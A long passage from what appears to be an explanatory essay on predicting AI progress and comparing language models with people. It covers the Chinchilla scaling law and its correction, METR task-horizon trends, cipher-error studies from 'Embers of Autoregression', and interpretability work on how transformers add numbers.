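| Understanding and control | People may be able to design AI that is transparent and demonstrably safe | AI is a black box, too complicated for proofs or control in advance | Language models are largely black boxes, and nobody can prove that one is safe |

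Salamon and her colleagues thought the evidence weakly favoured the view that intelligence is intelligible. Animals with larger brains tend to be more intelligent, which suggests that evolution could improve brains just by adding more of the same. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, elephants and primates, so it can't be very hard to evolve. And programmers can write a completely general learning algorithm in under 100 lines of code, although it would need unlimited computing power. Against this view, people are very good at seeing and navigating but struggle with long sums in their heads, which suggests that specialised skills evolve more easily than general ones.

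The evidence favours the unintelligible side on transparency and, so far, on gradual progress. But the same basic training method has produced models that write essays, prove theorems and fix software, which looks more like a general principle than a collection of tricks. I think the paper combined two questions that have turned out to be separate: whether a learning procedure is simple and general, and whether what it produces is easy to understand. The training procedure for a transformer fits on a page, but it produces billions of unlabelled numbers that are very hard to understand.

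These were reasonable hypotheses to form in ignorance, because the two sides disagreed about things people could later observe. Their main weakness is vagueness. Salamon and colleagues gave no dates or quantities, so two people could look at the same decade and disagree about whether AI had come "without much warning".

### A formula for prediction error

Companies can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they want to know in advance how large to make it and how much text to use. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 smaller models to find out. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights) and learned from between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The researchers then looked for a formula that fitted the results. Formulas of this kind are known as scaling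 laws, and theirs was

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

L is the loss, the average penalty per token when the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because many different words could follow a phrase like "She opened the door and saw a". The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text.

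The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) gives a formula that predicts a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from its number of parameters and training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 1.94. The constants were fitted to the measured losses of earlier training runs, so the forecast doesn't require a theory of how thoughts are formed.

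Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula puts its loss at about 1.99. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two models needed about the same amount. The formula therefore implies that a model a quarter of Gopher's size should predict text better for the same computation if it is trained on more than four times as much text.

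This contradicted the advice that developers were following. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded that someone with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly three. They traced much of the disagreement to an auxiliary assumption about the training schedule. A training program normally makes large adjustments to the model at first and smaller ones near the end. Kaplan's team had used one fixed schedule for every model and treated the loss partway through a long run as the loss a shorter run would reach. But a shorter run with a schedule fitted to its length reaches a lower loss, so training on less text looked worse than it was. This contributed to the conclusion that extra computation should go mostly into larger models.

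Hoffmann and colleagues tested their hypothesis by building the model with 70 billion parameters, Chinchilla. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large collection called the Pile. Because Chinchilla was trained on much more text, its training data might have included some of the Pile, so they gave more weight to exam-like questions and reasoning tasks, where it also did better overall. Chinchilla could have done worse than Gopher, which would have counted against the hypothesis. But they made only one comparison at that scale and had no runs at intermediate scales.

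### The later correction

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published formula did not fit the data well. They had no access to the original results, so they recovered 240 of them from the position and colour of the dots in one of the paper's charts. Fitting the same formula again gave

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366.

Two mistakes explained most of the difference. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term about 13 per cent too large at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the researchers had averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, which made the program that searched for the best constants stop too early. The researchers confirmed this after Besiroglu's team raised the problem.

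The original paper contained warning signs. Its published constants implied that the best model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, and the paper's other two methods supported about 20, as does the corrected formula. The paper also estimated, to within a thousandth, the rate at which the best model size grows with the budget. Besiroglu's team calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. In a separate check, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the chart again and found an interval more than forty times wider than the published one.

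For Chinchilla itself, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97 instead of 1.94. But the difference is much larger for models far beyond it. As size and data grow without limit, the predicted loss approaches 1.82 instead of 1.69. So researchers can agree closely about the models they have trained and still disagree about how much improvement is left.

A formula can fit existing models well and still forecast poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula only to training runs that used less computation, then used it to predict runs that used more. The largest predicted run used 50 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. The formula had described the complete data well, but it predicted the larger runs poorly, and did worse as the gap widened. Carnot's limit applies to engines not yet built because it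 follows from general principles about work and heat. The constants in the Chinchilla formula have no comparable principles behind them, so we have less reason to trust the formula far from the data.

### What a lower loss doesn't tell us

A loss of 1.99 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.6 per cent, as a geometric average, and a loss of 1.94 means about 14.4 per cent. Nobody could predict from that difference which exams Chinchilla would pass.

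The formula did not predict how Chinchilla would compare with Gopher in test scores or abusive language. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Chinchilla scored 43.6 per cent and Gopher 29.5, although earlier research had given little reason to expect better text prediction to help. The two models produced about the same amount of abusive language.

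One reason is that the loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by less than 0.001, which is too small a change to notice even though the model has learned arithmetic.

Experienced forecasters underestimated how quickly MMLU scores would rise. In 2021, 73 of them predicted on average that the best score would be 57.1 per cent in June 2022 and 63.4 per cent in June 2023. Chinchilla beat the 2023 figure in March 2022. The formula also doesn't determine which model a company should build. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but some developers train a small model on far more text because it will be cheaper to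 run.

### Measuring models by the length of a task

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures ability more directly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. One of the shortest is to say which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about 3 seconds. One of the longest is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, which takes about 8 hours. Skilled professionals spent more than 2,500 hours attempting the tasks. The researchers then gave each model about eight attempts at each task and fitted a curve:

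probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β (unrelated to the β in the scaling law) measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. That length is the time a person would take, not how long the model can work on its own, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

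GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240. Horizons for 80 per cent success are four to six times shorter than those for 50 per cent, but they double at nearly the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that if the best models now complete a task 50 per cent of the time, the best models about 14 months later should complete it 80 per cent of the time.

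Kwa and colleagues ran the kind of sensitivity check that Kelvin neglected. They varied the tasks, the models, the human times and the statistical method, and estimated when a model would first have a horizon of one working month (167 hours). Their central estimate was mid-2029, and 80 per cent of the results fell within about two years of one another. They said most of their uncertainty came from questions the check didn't cover, such as whether the trend would change and whether it would hold for real work.

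The trend did appear to change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. A horizon that doubles every 207 days grows about 3.4-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. In March 2026, METR reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that a correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, so 89 days is probably a little too short.

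Projecting forward from o3's 110 minutes with the 207-day doubling time gives a horizon of between five and six hours by March 2026. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model evaluated that month. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the task set, but it suggests that the longer trend's forecast was much too low. Kwa and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that progress might be speeding up.

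METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the trend to horizons of a working week, month and year, therefore leaves out any model above that limit. Its range of forecast dates reflects only the choice of models, not the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. Mythos is the last model on the plot that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed in October (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026), so we can't tell from the plot whether the faster trend has continued.

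The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially, but they question what each doubling means. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also note that for 29 per cent of the tasks the human time is an expert's estimate, because METR had no usable measurement.

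The human times also depend on who does the work. On some of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that the models' results were in line with the contractors' times. Models also did worse on messier tasks, such as those without clear feedback, although they improved at a similar rate on these. So the trend is good evidence that models are getting better at well-defined software work, but much weaker evidence for a forecast about a particular job.

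Kwa and colleagues use human time as a scale of difficulty, which doesn't require assuming that models and people use the same procedure. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model works through a task as a person would. Models quickly finish some tasks that would take people an extremely long time, but find some simple puzzles about space and movement surprisingly hard.

### LeCun's object on a table

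In January 2022, LeCun predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a model trained on text, however powerful it became, would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. His reasoning was that people learn this from experience and that no text explains it. By early 2023, OpenAI's models were answering questions like this correctly.

It was still a good hypothesis in the sense used here, because anyone could test it and it could turn out false. The likely mistake was assuming that text doesn't contain the information. Few people write that an object on a table moves with the table, but many describe waiters carrying drinks on trays or cups sliding about on a ship. A network trained to predict the next word in thousands of such passages may do better if it learns what they have in common.

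The failure refutes LeCun's claim about what a model trained on text can do, but not the claim that such a model works differently from a person. A person asked about the table might picture it moving, while a model might combine patterns from sentences about trays and ships, and both would say that the object moves. Very different processes would give the same answer to such an easy question, so a correct answer is weak evidence that they are alike.

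Someone who still thinks the processes differ needs to name a case where they should lead to different answers. We could ask what happens to a lamp that hangs just above the table, or to a marble that is free to roll on it. If a model kept saying that the lamp moves with the table, and people didn't, this would be some evidence that the model was relying on how such sentences usually continue. If it got every variation right, that explanation would become less likely, but the processes could still differ in some other way.

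## Predicting a language model's errors from its training task

Researchers can find cases where a language model and a person should give different answers by starting from a theory of how people think and looking for what the model lacks. They can also start from the model's training task and ask what mistakes that training would cause. The second approach needs no theory of human thought and has led to more precise predictions.

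### Starting from a theory of people

In *Why don't transformers think like humans?*, Khomyakov reviews several kinds of error that chatbots make, including mistakes with numbers and the "curse of inversion", where a model can name an actor's mother but can't name her son when given her name. He thinks all of these errors occur because transformers lack deep analogy, a hierarchy of schemes (the general patterns people use to organise what they know) and the ability to select which content matters for an inference.

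He then gives a more basic explanation from constructivism, a school of cognitive psychology. Constructivists hold that a person builds a model that predicts possible situations, and uses each incoming word or perception only to check it. Khomyakov argues that neural networks instead process an input signal, because they descend from the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the 1950s. Such a system depends too much on superficial noise and irrelevant information, and a transformer's attention can't compensate. Khomyakov thinks this is why transformers hallucinate, or produce fluent but false statements. He concludes that only a change of architecture, not more training data, can fix the problem.

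This argument depends on the constructivist account of people, an account that psychologists dispute. James Gibson, for example, argued that the light reaching our eyes contains enough information for us to perceive our surroundings without constructing a model of them. If he was even partly right, Khomyakov can't explain human accuracy just by saying that people construct and check models.

Even if constructivism is true, a machine might avoid these errors without working as people do, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. It also isn't clear that transformers lack what Khomyakov describes, since training corrects the network's predictions against real text, which is at least similar to checking a predictive model against input. Mikhailov (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Think?*, discusses predictive coding, a related theory in which the brain constantly predicts its input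 and learns from the errors. He concludes that the gap between human and machine intelligence is real but lies "within a common genus". He and Khomyakov therefore start from similar ideas about the brain but reach quite different verdicts on transformers.

The reversal curse may be explainable without comparing the model to people. Suppose the training text always names an actor before his mother. Training then adjusts the weights to make her name more probable after his, but not to make his name more probable after hers.

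### What next-word prediction should do to accuracy

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this kind of reasoning in *Embers of Autoregression* to predict language models' errors before testing for them. (Autoregression means predicting the next word from the previous ones.) They borrowed the approach from biology and cognitive science. For example, Clark's nutcracker is a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, so it needs a good memory for places. Someone who knew only this could predict that it would do better on spatial memory tests than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on stored seeds. Biologists found that it does. The prediction requires knowing what problem the bird has to solve, which is the first of Marr's questions, but not how its brain stores a location.

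The equivalent problem for a language model is to predict the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that a model would be more accurate when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. They also predicted that it would do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complicated, and that the probability of the question would sometimes affect accuracy, but less than that of the answer.

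One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". A person can decode a rot-13 message by counting back 13 letters each time, and this works equally well whether or not the result is a sensible sentence.

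Bayes' rule shows why it might make a difference to a language model:

P(answer | cipher text) is proportional to P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the cipher text, and the second measures how probable the answer is as a piece of text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned rot-13 imperfectly, so that "bjy" fits "owl" only nine times as well as it fits "own", and that the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" is a thousand times as probable as the same sentence ending in "owl". The odds are then 1,000 to 9, or about 111 to 1, in favour of the wrong answer. If the model had learned the cipher better, and "owl" fitted 100,000 times as well, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of the right answer. If it knew the cipher perfectly, "own" would have zero probability, however probable the sentence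 was.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look like those of a system that multiplies these numbers, not that the model itself multiplies them.

### The cipher results

To test the first prediction, they took 100 sentences from an online news service. They made a less probable version of each by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which turned the sentence about the bridge into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled most of the words to make a very improbable version, "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They encoded all three sets in rot-13 and checked that the encoded versions were about equally probable, so that only the answers differed in probability.

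GPT-4, in its version of June 2023, decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks:

| Task | GPT-4's accuracy when the answer is probable | When it is improbable |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
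| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

(In the swapping task the question and answer share most of their words, so it was hard to tell which one's probability mattered. Further experiments pointed to the answer.)

The content of the errors is even better evidence. McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar but implausible one, such as "otters" for "others". They predicted that models deciphering these sentences would replace the odd word with the expected one. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did this more often than they gave the correct word. Knowing only that language models are bad at ciphers would not have been enough to predict that GPT-4 would turn "otters" into "others".

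McCoy and colleagues tested the second prediction by trying all 25 possible shifts on ordinary sentences. In a large sample of web text, the most common shifts were 13, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 1 (the obvious choice for explaining the idea). GPT-4 scored 82 per cent with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2 and below 3 per cent with every other uncommon shift. The result doesn't fit the prediction perfectly, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which was by far the most common in the sample. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so the researchers could only suggest that it contained a different mixture of documents from the sample.

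The sorting results suggest that GPT-4 does worse on rare tasks because they are rare, not simply because they are harder. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80 per cent of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32 per cent of the time, and web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, at 82 and 80 per cent. In counting, its accuracy followed how common a number is more closely than how large it is, so it did better at counting 100 things than 83.

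The evidence for the third prediction was weaker. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21 per cent of ordinary sentences into rot-13 and 11 per cent of improbable ones, but the probability of the question had no clear effect on most of the other tasks, and in two of the counting tests it had a small effect opposite to the one predicted. McCoy and colleagues had predicted only that it would matter "sometimes", so these results don't refute the prediction, but that wording also makes it much less informative. They did find a large effect when they asked for birthdays, which a model can give only if they appeared in its training text. GPT-4 was right for 99 per cent of the most frequently mentioned people and 23 per cent of the least mentioned.

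None of this depends on how people decode ciphers, or on knowing the steps GPT-4 goes through. McCoy and colleagues found a regularity, but they can't tell from it what mechanism produces the answers. They also predicted only which of two cases would be harder, not by how much.

Some of these results can also be used to test Khomyakov's explanation, which is that transformers depend too heavily on the details of their input. GPT-4's multiplication results support it, because accuracy fell from 46 per cent when the numbers were in digits to 17 per cent when they were in words with alternating capitals, like "tWo HuNdReD". But it can't explain why GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own", because there the model gave too little weight to the input and too much to what usually comes next.

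### A model trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1. It did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 92 per cent for the most probable answers to 47 per cent for the least probable.

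The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared at first, possibly because o1 got nearly everything right. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. With ciphers, it did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answers were very probable, but better with 13 when they were less probable.

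They also measured difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on mistakes, by the number of tokens in o1's written reasoning. OpenAI hid this reasoning from users but reported its token count. On all four tasks where they varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens for improbable answers. It also formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-4, but used far more tokens than it did for first letters. On three other pairs of common and rare tasks, it used about as many tokens for the rare task as for the common one.

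This was a less risky test than the original one. McCoy and colleagues expected o1's training in reasoning to reduce the effect of probability and its training in next-word prediction to preserve it, but they didn't say beforehand which influence would be stronger. If the effect had vanished, they could have attributed that to the training in reasoning. To make firmer predictions about models with several kinds of training, researchers would need to estimate how much each kind matters.

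The improvement is also relevant to Khomyakov's claim that only a new architecture can fix hallucinations. OpenAI hasn't published exactly how o1 works, but it attributes the model's abilities to additional training and longer reasoning. This suggests developers can greatly reduce some errors without replacing the transformer. It doesn't refute Khomyakov's claim, since decoding a cipher is a different task and o1 still made mistakes.

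These scores are out of date. Developers have released much more capable models since 2024, and a model that can write and run a short program could decode a shuffled sentence as easily as an ordinary one. The hypothesis could still hold for newer models, because it concerns which cases are harder. To test it on a current model, a researcher would have to find tasks on which the model still makes mistakes, or compare how many tokens it uses for probable and improbable answers. If the model made many mistakes but no more on improbable answers than on probable ones, that would count against the hypothesis for that model.

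### What an odd error proves

We would expect a pupil who could decode messages with shifts of 1 and 3 to manage a shift of 2. GPT-4's failure to do so doesn't prove that it had no understanding of ciphers, because a system can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability in question. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that people who compare humans with machines should separate performance from competence, as psychologists already do when they study infants and animals.

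In one test in *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to replace each letter of a sentence with the one to its right on a keyboard, and it got no sentences right. A person could do this by looking at a keyboard, which GPT-4 didn't have. When the researchers included the keyboard layout in the question, it got 1 per cent right, and when they listed the replacement for every letter, it got 12 per cent. The typical number of corrections needed per sentence fell from 18 to 8 and then to 4. So missing information explained much of the original failure, but GPT-4 was still unreliable when given everything it needed.

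The same question arises about theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered "chocolate". Ullman concluded that such models probably don't have theory of mind. But Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors came from failing to work out that people can see into a transparent bag. Many disappeared when the researchers stated this explicitly.

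This weakens Ullman's conclusion, though a hint can also give away the answer. A better test would keep the hint and add that the person is blindfolded. If the person knows what the label says, a model that tracks beliefs should then go back to answering "chocolate", while a model that merely responds to the hint would answer "popcorn".

Performance can overstate competence too. GPT-4 matched people on published false-belief tests, but those tests were probably in its training text. On new tests written to avoid this problem, it scored about 10 percentage points below people.

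### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should expect even very capable AI systems to fail at some things people find obvious. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are a great many possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them would be arbitrary, they think intelligent systems can't all be ranked on a single scale. If they are right, a ridiculous mistake shows only that a machine has a blind spot, not that its intelligence is far below ours.

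An intelligence can be called familiar to the extent that it thinks like us, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. It is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. Seeing two equal lines as different lengths might look absurd next to a machine's measurements, but nobody takes this error as proof that people lack general intelligence. Psychologists use such illusions to study how vision works.

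An odd error can therefore be good evidence that a system works strangely inside but weak evidence that it is unintelligent. For example, some image-recognition networks mistake a panda for a gibbon after invisible changes to the photograph. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite research by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such networks respond consistently to patterns that people can't see. The networks had learned something real about the images, though not what people use to recognise them.

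A critic could reply that this makes the idea of strange intelligence too easy to defend. If we expect a strange intelligence to fail in surprising places, no particular failure can count against the claim that a system has such an intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly avoid this problem by limiting their point to failures on a single task or a small range of tasks. Widespread failure would still count against the claim, because they define general intelligence as success with a broad range of goals. The idea is also more useful when someone can predict where the failures will be, as McCoy and colleagues did with improbable sentences.

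Keller and Eisenmann also reject all-or-nothing verdicts, because cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people too. They think that people who dismiss the possibility of machine thought often assume a system either has it at the human level or doesn't have it at all, and so take any task on which people succeed and models fail as proof that models don't think. Given GPT-4's cipher scores, it would be misleading to say either that it can decode shift ciphers or that it can't. But saying that a model has "some understanding" is no more testable unless we also say which tasks it should succeed at.

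Another mistake they discuss is to assume that a simple training task can produce only simple processing. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. So although McCoy and colleagues showed that next-word prediction affects how GPT-4 decodes a cipher, we can't infer that GPT-4 only recalls which words tend to occur together.

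### Are people affected too?

People recognise common words faster than rare ones and find probable sentences easier to read. They also correct what they read without noticing. In one experiment that McCoy and colleagues describe, people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues think people decoding the sentence about the owl's bridge might well write "own", as GPT-4 did.

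The size of probability's effect on a model might show that the model works differently from us, but the existence of an effect isn't enough. McCoy and colleagues suspect that probability would affect people much less, because someone who knows how to count back through the alphabet can use the same method for any shift and any sentence. But they acknowledge that they can't be certain without giving the tasks to people, which they didn't do.

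"Embers of Autoregression" recommends working out what a model's errors depend on before asking whether the model resembles a person. Researchers who begin with tests designed for people will mostly find the mistakes that people make. For example, an ordinary test of rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, would use ordinary sentences and so would miss the effect of improbable ones on the model's accuracy.

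Researchers could compare people and a model directly by giving them the same encoded sentences and letting both write out their working, with plenty of time for the people. If people decoded the shuffled sentences as accurately as the ordinary ones and the model did not, this would be good evidence that the model was not simply counting back letter by letter as the people were. If people's accuracy fell just as much as the model's, the cipher results would give us no reason to think the two work differently.

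## Adding two numbers: a transformer's method and a person's

McCoy and colleagues didn't give their ciphers to people, so they had no human results to compare with the models' results. For addition, we have evidence about both. Researchers have looked inside several transformers as they add, and psychologists have timed people doing sums since at least the early 1970s. We can therefore compare the two procedures (Marr's second question) and test, on one small task, the claim that transformers don't think like humans.

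One way people add numbers is the written method taught in school. To add 36 and 59, a pupil adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 and 5 to get 9. The answer is 95.

### How Anthropic traced the sum

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds the same two numbers. Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of units called neurons. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku's neurons using 30 million units called features. Only a few hundred features are active at any point in a text, and many have a recognisable meaning.

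To find out what a feature does when the model adds, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated the feature. Then, for 36 + 59, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer, and removed the connections that made little difference. The remaining connections formed a diagram of the steps that might have produced 95.

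One path in the diagram estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates another for sums near 92. A second path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. No step in the diagram carries a 1. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the answer. Because numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, the estimate can be wrong by up to 4 without changing the answer.

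The network needs the lookup step because a single feature can't pick out a sum such as 5 directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. To detect 5, it would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But together, those two pairs make the same contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the totals for the first two pairs are both above zero, at least one of the others must be too, and the feature will wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network avoids this by first detecting particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, and then combining the results.

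The diagram describes the imitation network, so the researchers tested it by changing features inside Haiku itself. When they suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, the path for the last digit stopped working, the estimate stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. That answer keeps the 9 in the tens place and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But when they suppressed the feature for the 9 in 59, Haiku answered 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning would give, so the diagram evidently leaves out part of the mechanism.

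A better test came from texts that don't look like sums. Given a list of references, Haiku predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active there too. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is much more informative than finding that a model fails when some part is missing, because the researchers could predict which digit would change and what it would become.

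The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes. Their diagrams also show where information moves between positions in the text, but not why attention moves it. Haiku could have a carrying step in a part that the imitation network doesn't capture, so the evidence that it uses the two paths is stronger than the evidence that it uses nothing else.

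### Dials or rules of thumb?

Two other teams studied smaller models whose weights are public, and described addition in different terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They found that nine quantities capture most of what matters for addition. One is the size of the number, and the other eight give its position on four circular dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. They propose that the models add two numbers by adding their angles on each dial. For 36 + 59, this works as follows:

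| Marks on the dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

The last dial alone is unreliable because neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small inaccuracy would give 94 or 96. On the dial with 10 marks they are 36° apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. As in Haiku, the approximate size and the exact last digit together determine the answer.

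To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum, replaced the model's 4,096 internal values for the first number with those from a different sum, and measured how far the answer moved towards the other sum's answer. Replacing the values in full raised that answer's score by up to 8.3 points. Using only what the nine quantities could reproduce raised it by up to 7.2, compared with 6.1 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. The effect disappeared when they matched the numbers to the dials in a random order.

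They could not find the step that turns the dials for two numbers into the dials for their sum. A network could do it with the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b,

but they only conjecture that the models use it. They also accept that the dials may be one method among several, particularly in Llama, where the evidence was weaker.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia, along with two versions of Llama 3. They concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules of thumb. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Another kind of neuron responds when the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but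 together the rules give 158 a higher score than any other number.

They sorted 91 per cent of the most important neurons by type of rule, then switched off one type at a time. On average, this lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on problems that the rule should help with. Accuracy fell less on problems that, according to their explanation, the rule shouldn't affect. Testing those problems too protects them from the mistake about the Donkey Kong transistor.

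Nikankin and colleagues also suspected that Llama got some problems wrong because too few rules applied to them, but on average more rules applied to those problems than to the ones it got right. The rules gave the right answer slightly less support when Llama got a problem wrong. The researchers also point out that they looked for rules people would recognise, which may not be the best way to divide up what the neurons do.

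The two teams disagree partly about description. A neuron that is active for every sum ending in 5 can be described as following a simple rule or as responding to one position on the dial with 10 marks. The difference matters more for a rule such as "the answer is between 150 and 180", which doesn't naturally correspond to a position on the dials. The teams also disagree about whether one procedure handles every sum or many independent rules happen to support the same answer.

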